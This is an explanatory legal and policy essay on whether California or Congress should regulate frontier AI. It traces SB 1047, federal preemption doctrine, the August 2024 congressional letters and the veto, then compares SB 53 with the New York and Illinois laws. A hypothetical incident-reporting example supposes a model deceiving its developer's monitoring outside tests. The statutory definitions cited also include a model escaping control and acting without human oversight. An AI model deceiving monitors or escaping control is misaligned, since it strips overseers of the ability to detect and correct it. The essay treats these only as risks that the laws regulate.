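# State versus federal competence to regulate frontier AI in the SB 1047 debate

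## What SB 1047 proposed and how American law divides regulatory power

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, trained with very large amounts of computing power. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, represents San Francisco, where much of the industry has its offices. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

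Companies build frontier models in a few places and sell them everywhere, so the bill prompted debate over whether a state should write such rules, as well as the usual dispute over costs and benefits. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that OpenAI argued the bill's concern with national-security risks made it better suited to federal than to state action.

### The final text

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor applied only to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and cost more than $100 million in computing at average cloud prices. The definition also included models that companies made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

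These numbers were high for the time. *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the most advanced existing models at roughly a tenth of the main threshold, so the duties would have applied to future models. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the computing thresholds every year. Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

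The duties all concerned the risk of a "critical harm". SB 1047 defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it; and other comparably serious harms. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

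Before training began, a developer had to put in place a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to describe a testing procedure, including how the tests dealt with changes others might later make to the model, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. It had to be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was complying. The developer, rather than the state, chose the tests. The developer published a redacted copy of the protocol and had to show the Attorney General the full version on request.

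The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Earlier wording had alarmed open-source developers, who publish a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) for anyone to download. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) assured Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, that developers did not have to be able to shut down models that had left their possession.

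Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. No official had to approve a model first, and Wiener's letter contrasted this with the licensing that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to the US Senate. The bill instead required a yearly outside audit from January 2026, an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for employees who reported concerns to the state. Operators of large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

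Enforcement fell to the Attorney General, who could sue for injunctions and damages, including punitive damages. Civil penalties for breaching the safety duties applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped them at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, that comes to about $10 million and $30 million. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

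The Government Operations Agency would have written the rules, but a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve its regulations and guidance. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Assembly's speaker would have chosen two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the last two members. The June draft had a more extensive structure, with a Frontier Model Division to review certifications, accredit auditors and charge fees. MultiState, in *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, called the removal of this planned agency the biggest change in the August amendments.

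Wiener, the bill's author, explained in his letter that its duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were located. A company that trained its models in Texas would have had to comply unless it left the Californian market entirely. That is a natural reading of the bill, but the enrolled text has no clause on territory. It defines a developer as a person who trains a covered model, and only the definition of critical infrastructure refers to effects "in the state".

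### From outline to veto

The episode took about a year. In September 2023 Wiener published a framework as SB 294. His office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* described it as an "intent bill", which is used to draw comment on an idea before the full text exists. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024 (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB1047*, 2024), and the Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.

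Three Assembly committees then approved it: Privacy and Consumer Protection in June, Judiciary on 2 July and Appropriations on 15 August. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists a new amended text within days of each approval. The August changes mattered most to developers. Kohler notes that they dropped the new agency, narrowed what the state could do before any harm had occurred, removed criminal penalties for perjury, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care.

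The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Wiener's office, gives the vote as 49–15, while FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 votes in favour. The Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29–9 (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). The bill went to Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September. His objections included the choice of which models to cover (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

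### How the Constitution divides the power to regulate

American states can legislate on safety without federal permission. Each state has a general authority, called the police power, to protect the health, safety and welfare of its people, and the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states or the people whatever powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The standard example is *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the Supreme Court upheld a state law that allowed Cambridge to fine adults who refused a smallpox vaccination. SB 1047 rested on the same authority. In the bill's findings, the California Legislature cited the possibility that AI would create new threats to public safety, including weapons of mass destruction, as a reason to act.

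Congress has no general power of that kind. Each of its statutes must rest on a power listed in the Constitution, and for business regulation this is usually the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts read the commerce power broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid Californians to grow cannabis at home for medical use, even though state law allowed it, because home growing, added up across the country, affects a national market. A model sold by subscription in every state falls much more clearly within the commerce power, so Congress could have used that power to set safety rules for frontier AI in 2024.

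Both governments may therefore act on the same subject, but under the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, valid federal law prevails when the two conflict. In *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), the Supreme Court sided with Thomas Gibbons, who ran a steamboat service under a federal licence in competition with a monopoly New York had granted in its waters.

This displacement of state law is called preemption. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, and in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) the Court relied on that clause to stop states from using their consumer-protection laws against airfare advertisements.

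Courts can also infer preemption where Congress has not mentioned it. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot regulate it at all, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear power plant safety is one such field. California had barred new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste, and in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) the Supreme Court let the ban stand only because it accepted that the state's motive was economic. If Congress had occupied the field of frontier AI safety, SB 1047 could hardly have been defended the same way, since its declared purpose was safety.

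Conflict preemption is narrower and removes only the state rule that clashes with federal law. A state rule may clash because it is impossible to comply with both. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), state-law claims against makers of generic drugs failed because state law demanded a stronger warning while federal law required them to copy the brand-name label. A state rule may also clash by obstructing the purpose of the federal one. *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) blocked a lawsuit that would in effect have made airbags compulsory, because federal regulators in the 1980s had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints.

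Since *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), courts have presumed that Congress does not mean to override the states' police powers unless that purpose is clear, although the Supreme Court no longer applies the presumption to statutes with an express preemption clause. Preemption also requires a federal law, so a federal decision not to regulate does not bind anyone unless Congress puts it into a statute. In *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Court rejected oil companies' argument that Congress, having let its own price controls lapse, must have wanted a free market, and that Puerto Rico therefore could not regulate their profit margins on gasoline.

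### What federal law there was in 2024

Much of the argument over SB 1047 depends on this last rule, because no federal statute on frontier AI safety existed in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the existing law that the bill would join in three entries, all sections of California's Government Code about state agencies. The nearest federal statute the committee discussed was the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, EO 14110, gave instructions to federal agencies and imposed some reporting duties on developers, but it did not purport to displace state law.

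Other federal statutes were only marginally relevant. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for content that other people supply, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Courts had not settled whether it protects text that a model generates. Section 230 might have mattered in a lawsuit over a particular output, but it probably could not have stopped California from requiring a safety protocol.

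Federal law therefore contained little that could preempt SB 1047, but the California Legislature prepared for the possibility. One section provided that the new chapter would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted it, which the Supremacy Clause would have ensured anyway. Another exempted products where the bill's requirements would strictly conflict with a federal contract. The bill also required developers to consider guidance from NIST and its U.S. AI Safety Institute, and required the state's own audit rules and guidance to be consistent with that federal work. These requirements would have given some legal weight in California to guidance that was voluntary elsewhere in the country.

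Opponents in Congress could point only to possible future federal law. House Science Committee Democrats wrote to the Assembly's speaker against the bill, noting that federal agencies and Congress "are contemplating additional rules", but rules that have not been adopted do not preempt state law. The constitutional objection open to them was the dormant Commerce Clause, the limit on state laws that courts infer from the commerce power even when Congress has not acted. Otherwise, they had to argue that California should not regulate even though the law allowed it to. Kohler reports that Wiener had said he would welcome a strong federal statute that preempted his own bill.

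## Three meanings of state competence: legal power, expertise and deference

"Competence" can mean legal authority, as when a court is competent to hear a case, or skill, as when a surgeon is competent. People who said in 2024 that California was the wrong government to regulate frontier AI sometimes meant that it lacked the legal power and sometimes that it lacked the knowledge. Others accepted that California could pass such a law, and perhaps run it well, but thought it should leave the subject to Congress. Participants in the debate often treated these claims about legal power, expertise and deference as one, although each needs its own evidence.

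### What each claim needs

Courts decide whether a state has legal power by reading the Constitution, federal statutes and earlier decisions, and their answer can differ from one section of a bill to another. For SB 1047, the main question was whether the bill violated the dormant Commerce Clause, and how well California's officials understood AI would not have affected the answer. In *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court showed deference by letting the Massachusetts legislature choose between rival medical opinions about vaccination.

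To show that California lacked the expertise to regulate frontier AI, a critic would have to compare it with the federal government on how many people each employed who could evaluate a model, what each could pay them, how much access developers gave each, and whether each could see classified information about weapons. Showing that the subject is hard proves little, because it is hard for federal officials too. Expertise is also a matter of degree, and a state can make up for a shortage by hiring people, using federal guidance, requiring outside audits, or writing duties that leave less to officials' judgement.

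The claim that a state should defer to Congress holds if the whole country has a strong interest in the subject, Congress will probably act soon enough to make waiting tolerable, and a state law would do more harm in the meantime than no law. The evidence includes the progress of bills in Congress and the likely harm from accidents or misuse that a state law might prevent while Congress deliberates. Someone who thinks the country does not yet need rules can argue against a state law without predicting when Congress will act, but that is an argument against regulation at any level.

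Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. California could have employed the best nuclear engineers in the country in 1983 and still had no power over the safety of nuclear plants, because federal law occupied that field. A small state with no AI specialists has the same police power as California. But a state can defer only if it has the power to act, so a successful constitutional objection would have made the argument about deference unnecessary.

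To sort the documents, we can ask whether each objection would still apply if Congress had passed the text of SB 1047 word for word. If it would, it is an objection to the bill, even if the critic presents it as one about states. For example, the complaint that computing power is a poor measure of danger would apply equally to a federal version, while the complaint that only the federal government can negotiate with other countries would not, because it concerns state competence.

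### The congressional letters of August 2024

Most of what California's members of Congress wrote that month would also have applied to a federal bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, sent Wiener a letter on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She opened with her committee's jurisdiction over AI, but her arguments concerned the bill itself. She wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations developers would need were underdeveloped. She thought the bill concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms already occurring, such as misinformation and discrimination. She also expected its liability rules to discourage companies from releasing open models. She asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, but did not ask it to wait for Congress.

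Part of her economic argument was specific to state regulation. She warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently withheld its multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from Europe. A company can escape one state's law more easily than a national one, so this risk would be smaller under a federal statute. The rest of her case would also have applied to a federal version of SB 1047. She cited a July report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised against restricting open models for the time being.

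The dispute over immature science was narrower than it looked. Lofgren said the bill made firms follow NIST guidance that did not yet exist. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the guidance was not compulsory and that leading developers had already promised the White House they would run safety tests. The final text supports him on the first point, since it required developers only to consider NIST's guidance. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance but pointed to a detailed draft from July. Developers could therefore run tests, but they had no settled standard for deciding when a model had passed.

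This gap could have supported an argument about expertise, though Lofgren did not make it in her letter to Wiener. Officials need little skill to enforce a settled standard, but without one, the Attorney General and the courts would have had to judge for themselves whether a developer had taken reasonable care. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Frontier Model Division in the June draft would have advised the Attorney General on possible violations and written model jury instructions for these cases. Developers had complained about a new regulator, but removing the division in August, as Anthropic had suggested, probably left the state less able to judge their work.

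On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill: Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. According to a *San Francisco Chronicle* report carried by Industry Insider, they acknowledged it was "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to comment on state legislation. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes their argument that the bill posed economic risks "with very little public safety benefit". They also thought it unreasonable to expect developers to control everything users did with a model.

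The eight members did not oppose state AI laws in general. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that they said more than 30 other AI bills before the California legislature, on matters such as synthetic pornography and election advertisements, had "a firmer evidentiary basis". Khanna had separately agreed that legislation was needed but objected that this bill would be ineffective, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Deference played some part in their case. Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) quotes a letter sent to them after the veto, which said they had presented work in Congress and federal agencies as an alternative to California's bill.

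Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, complained that California had misused its expertise. Her statement of 16 August, most of which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047*, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She also wrote that she wanted California to lead in AI while protecting consumers, and she referred readers to the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li for a better approach. KQED reported that in a radio interview later that month she said California had the technological knowledge and a responsibility to do the right thing.

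Pelosi also described the work under way in Washington, including a bipartisan House task force on AI. That passage leans towards deference to Congress, but she wrote that Congress's review was coming down to "if and what standards and guardrails" it should enact. If Congress had not decided whether to legislate, California could not know what it would be waiting for, which weakens the case for deference.

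### Deference stated outright

Three days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the deference claim plainly in a letter to Robert Rivas, the Assembly's speaker. They recalled that they had fought to protect California's privacy laws and its exemption under the Clean Air Act from federal preemption, but argued that state legislatures should defer when "the federal interest is substantial", as they believed it was for SB 1047's subject. Their history gives the claim weight because it shows that they did not prefer federal law on principle. They also implicitly conceded California's legal power, since they asked the Assembly to hold back without saying that it had to.

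They argued that frontier AI was a federal matter because the federal government would have to negotiate rules for AI with other countries, the United States could lose its lead over China, and Congress was working out how to protect the public without suppressing innovation. They also argued that open models cross state lines, which affects how effective any single state's rule can be. To show that federal lawmakers knew the subject, they cited fifteen Science Committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risks were a major focus, and a committee staff that included scientists and engineers.

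Some of these reasons apply just as well to the laws they had defended. Personal data also crosses borders, and the federal government negotiated with the European Union over transfers of it while California's privacy law was in force. The Clean Air Act is a better contrast, because Congress wrote California's special position into the statute. In September 2018, Pelosi appeared beside Wiener to support his state net neutrality bill, which required internet providers to treat traffic equally after federal regulators had repealed a national rule. She said the legislation would lead the way (Nancy Pelosi's office, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018). Internet traffic is no more local than a chatbot, so national reach cannot be the whole reason for deference. The argument has to rest mostly on reasons particular to frontier AI, such as competition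 with China.

Lofgren and Eshoo did not name a pending federal bill on catastrophic AI risk or say when one might pass. Hearings show that Congress was learning about the subject, but not that it was about to legislate. Lofgren and Eshoo also did not ask California to defer to Congress on everything. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute, its proposed public computing cluster, and they welcomed its public reporting requirements. A federal interest that ruled out all state action on the subject would have ruled out those requirements too. They seem to have wanted California to leave the duty to prevent critical harms to Congress, while accepting that the state could require some transparency. SB 53, the law California enacted in 2025, consists largely of the kinds of provision they supported.

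Some business and policy groups also argued for deference. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would "duplicate the federal efforts". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* objected that the bill departed from the direction suggested by the Senate's bipartisan working group on AI and would make California an outlier. Duplication is a weak objection if the federal efforts are voluntary, as NIST's guidance was, because a state rule that makes a voluntary practice compulsory adds a legal obligation, whether or not that is desirable. OpenAI's argument for deference, that national-security risks belong with the federal government, did not depend on duplication.

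Wiener would have accepted a federal law in place of his own, but unlike these critics, he thought California had a duty to act while Congress did not. Gandhi added that members of Congress who considered state action inappropriate could pass a law to override it. That possibility answers the fear that a state would permanently fix national policy, but it depends on Congress agreeing on a replacement, and developers would still bear compliance costs until then.

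Asking a state to defer also creates an expectation that Congress will act. After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Pelosi and other members who had opposed the bill, urging them to pass federal versions of the provisions they had supported, starting with whistleblower protection (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*). On the day of the veto, Lofgren repeated her view that the issue "should be handled at the federal level" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). She introduced this view with "I also believe", after her point about the need for empirical data, which suggests she saw them as separate objections.

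In their separate August statements, Lofgren, Eshoo and Pelosi did not argue that California lacked the legal power to pass SB 1047. The following year, state legislators questioned Congress's power instead, when it considered a moratorium on state AI laws. The California Assembly Democrats' *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) reports that they suggested the moratorium might violate the Tenth Amendment, citing *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could not order states to keep sports gambling illegal. The precedent gives them limited support, because the Court also confirmed that Congress can displace state law by regulating private parties or giving them federal rights, and it treated the airline deregulation statute as an example. The same legislators defended the states' power to regulate AI but conceded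 that a patchwork of state rules was undesirable.

### The veto message

In his message to the State Senate of 29 September, Newsom (2024) did not claim that California lacked the legal power to regulate AI, and he never mentioned preemption or interstate commerce. He began with the state's stake in the industry, writing that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and said he took seriously the responsibility to regulate the industry.

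Newsom's objections were to the bill's design, and would have applied equally to the same bill in Congress. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted a framework based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

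On state competence, he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's possible national-security implications. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act, but it had to rest on evidence and science. He thus rejected both the broad deference claim that Lofgren and Eshoo had put to the Assembly six weeks earlier and OpenAI's claim about national security.

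Newsom's "may well be" still stops short of saying that California should act alone, and his reference to Congress implies that a federal law would weaken the case for a state one. He also cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute's work on national-security guidance, which could be read as deference to federal expertise. But in the same paragraph he cited risk analyses that state agencies were carrying out under his executive order of September 2023. He seems to have wanted California to use federal science without waiting for a federal statute.

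Pressure from Pelosi and other members of Congress may have counted for more than Newsom acknowledged in his veto message, but his other decisions fit what he wrote about the state's role. He signed 17 AI-related bills that year, by the count of a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which applies to frontier developers. The 2025 analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggests that the legislature's own staff also understood the veto as a demand for better evidence. Newsom's complaint about size thresholds looks less firm in retrospect, because SB 53 also identifies frontier models by 10^26 operations of training compute, but he did not retreat from the view that California could regulate them.

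The table lists the positions on competence separately from the objections to the bill itself.

| Who and when (2024) | Position on California's competence | Position on the bill itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lofgren, 7 August | No claim against the state as such | Immature science; harm to open models and the state's economy |
| Wiener, 11 August | California should use its power while Congress does not act | Modest duties that developers had already promised to meet |
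| Eight House Democrats, 15 August | Some deference to federal work, but support for other state AI bills | Weak evidence; unreasonable demands on developers |
| Pelosi, 16 August | California has the knowledge and should lead; Congress is still deciding | Well-intentioned but ill informed |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Deference, because of a substantial federal interest | Weak evidence; harm to open models and competition |
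| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 22 August | Deference, because the bill duplicates federal efforts | Premature |
| OpenAI, August | Deference on national-security risks | Left to the section on national security |
| Newsom, 29 September | The state has a role and may act alone if Congress does not | Wrong threshold; too little evidence |

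## The objection that states would create a patchwork of rules

Some of the groups that wanted California to leave frontier AI to Congress predicted that if California passed its own law, other states would pass different ones, and companies that sell nationwide would have to obey them all. Lobbyists and lawyers call such a set of rules a patchwork. The objection is to the combined effect of many laws, so it can hold even if each law is sensible. It is a policy objection, separate from the constitutional test for burdens on interstate commerce.

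### The steps of the argument

Critics argue that if one state regulates frontier AI, others will follow, and their rules will differ because separate legislatures write them. One training run may cost more than $100 million and produces a single set of weights, so a developer cannot build a different model for each state and must make one model satisfy them all. The developer would therefore spend more on lawyers, tests and paperwork, while the public would be no safer than under one good national law.

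Opponents of SB 1047 relied on the patchwork argument less than the later debate might suggest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce used it in one sentence of its August 2024 letter, warning that "a potential new patchwork of regulations" could hinder the use of open-source models. That month NetChoice (2024), a trade association, and seven other groups asked Newsom for a veto. They complained about compliance costs and uncertainty over which models the bill covered, but did not mention other states' laws. Their complaints would have applied equally to a federal bill with the same wording.

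The argument became much more prominent in 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI. That August, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged Newsom to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" between California's requirements and those of other democratic governments (Lehane, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025). At a House hearing the next month, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said that about a thousand pieces of state legislation would create "a patchwork of indecision" (Route Fifty, *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork of indecision’ from state AI laws*).

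### Duplication, variation and conflict

How much harm a patchwork does depends on how the rules differ. If two states impose the same duty but each requires its own form or fee, the duplication costs a company money and staff time but does not change its conduct. If one state allows fifteen days for a report and another allows three, a company can comply everywhere by following the strictest rule, although it bears the cost of that rule even in states that chose a looser one. Rules truly conflict only if obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Spending more on compliance does not solve a conflict, so the company has to treat the two states differently or leave one of them.

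A company can satisfy every state by following the strictest rule when the rules differ only in degree, such as in a number of hours. If states require different things, the company has to do all of them, and each new law adds to the list. Fifty states that each required different safety tests could impose a heavy burden even if none of their rules conflicted.

Safety laws seldom conflict outright, because they usually set minimums. If one state forbids the release of a dangerous model and its neighbour allows it, the developer can obey both by not releasing the model. This may still be objectionable, because the stricter state has decided the matter for its neighbour. At the House hearing Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, said the founders had rejected letting "one state rule another by virtue of the size of its economy". This objection to spillovers is in tension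 with the patchwork objection, because developers who follow one state's rule everywhere face a uniform rule, even if the wrong legislature wrote it.

### From one law to three

The patchwork objection was easy to answer in 2024 because no other state had a comparable law, so SB 1047 would have been the only set of state rules that a frontier developer had to meet. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, was still the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

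This reply is accurate, but it does not address the prediction of a patchwork. Because every patchwork starts with a single law, a legislature that considers only its own bill will always underestimate the total. We can judge the prediction by what other states did after California acted.

Some states did follow California. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports in 2026 but plans to bring it back. Three states, including California, passed laws in about ten months, which is well short of fifty, though the number may still rise.

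The prediction that the rules would differ has so far been less accurate. New York's legislature did begin with its own design. The original RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* summarises critical harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. SB 1047 set its threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. If both bills had become law as first passed, developers would have had to write safety protocols around two definitions of critical harm.

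Hochul objected that the New York bill lacked "adequate specificity", and agreed changes with the legislature before she signed it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the resulting amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says Illinois lawmakers then largely modelled their bill on the two earlier laws. By July, the three laws were "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

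This is good evidence that states can coordinate without Congress, but weaker evidence about SB 1047. The laws that New York and Illinois copied are mainly about disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing particular standards. States can copy that kind of rule easily because the developer supplies most of the content. SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, and courts in different states might have interpreted that duty differently even if every legislature had used the same words.

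### One developer under three laws

The three laws use nearly identical definitions. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Both reserve their heaviest duties for "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. California uses the same thresholds. All three define catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's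 escape from its developer's or user's control.

A large developer has to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. New York and Illinois list the same ten subjects for the framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of model weights, and risks from the company's own use of its models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York as identical. One document can therefore serve all three states. Each new model also needs a transparency report, which New York and Illinois allow to be part of a system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. Illinois also requires a large developer's summaries of its risk assessments to be machine-readable, and the developer can use that format everywhere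 because the other two states do not forbid it.

Incident reporting shows how this works in practice. Suppose that in 2028, when all three laws are fully in force, a large developer learns on a Monday morning that one of its models has been deceiving the company's monitoring outside any test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If nobody is in immediate danger, the company has 72 hours, until Thursday morning, to report to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. California allows 15 days for a report to its emergency services office. The company can send all four offices the same short statement by Thursday, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies and a plain description. New York and Illinois let it correct the statement later.

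If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 gives that deadline for California, and the New York and Illinois statutes set the same one. The states therefore differ only on less urgent incidents, for which California is more lenient.

Lawyers disagree about how much that difference matters. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls the 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's and concludes that New York has created "another unique state standard". The standard is different, but a company that meets it also meets California's. The drawback is that engineers may have to report before they understand what went wrong, which makes California's extra time of little use to them. Developers that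 follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already need a fast procedure. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

Audits are the largest substantive difference. From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have access to unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. A compliance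 programme built for California would therefore not satisfy Illinois law, but one built for Illinois would break no California rule, and its auditor would be examining practices that all three states regulate. Using one programme in every state would become harder if another state required audits under different standards. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has argued that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure, and on that point the Illinois statute refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

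Developers cannot merge some of the duties that different states impose. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement detailing their ownership and contacts and to renew it every two years, while Illinois requires much the same statement every year. Each state also charges developers a share of the cost of running its law. Under both laws, developers must summarize their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and send the summaries to a separate office in each state.

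| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Can one procedure serve all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Yes, on the earliest date |
| Published framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Yes, one document |
| Report of a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Yes, within 72 hours |
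| Report of imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | Yes |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly | Yes, if it meets Illinois's rules |
| Disclosure statement and fees | None | Every two years | Yearly | No, each state needs its own |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | No, penalties can add up |

The duties in the New York and Illinois laws apply in addition to those under other laws. A large developer that failed to publish its framework could therefore face a first penalty of up to $1 million in each of those states and in California. Because a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the $3 million total would be at most 0.6 percent of its revenue.

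States could remove much of the duplication themselves by accepting compliance with one another's laws, which would not need an act of Congress. New York and Illinois each allow regulators to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules, New York for incident reports and Illinois more broadly, provided the federal rules also require audits. Neither law does the same for compliance with another state's law. In 2025, Lehane asked California to go further by accepting companies that signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Illinois did prevent a patchwork within its own borders by barring its cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

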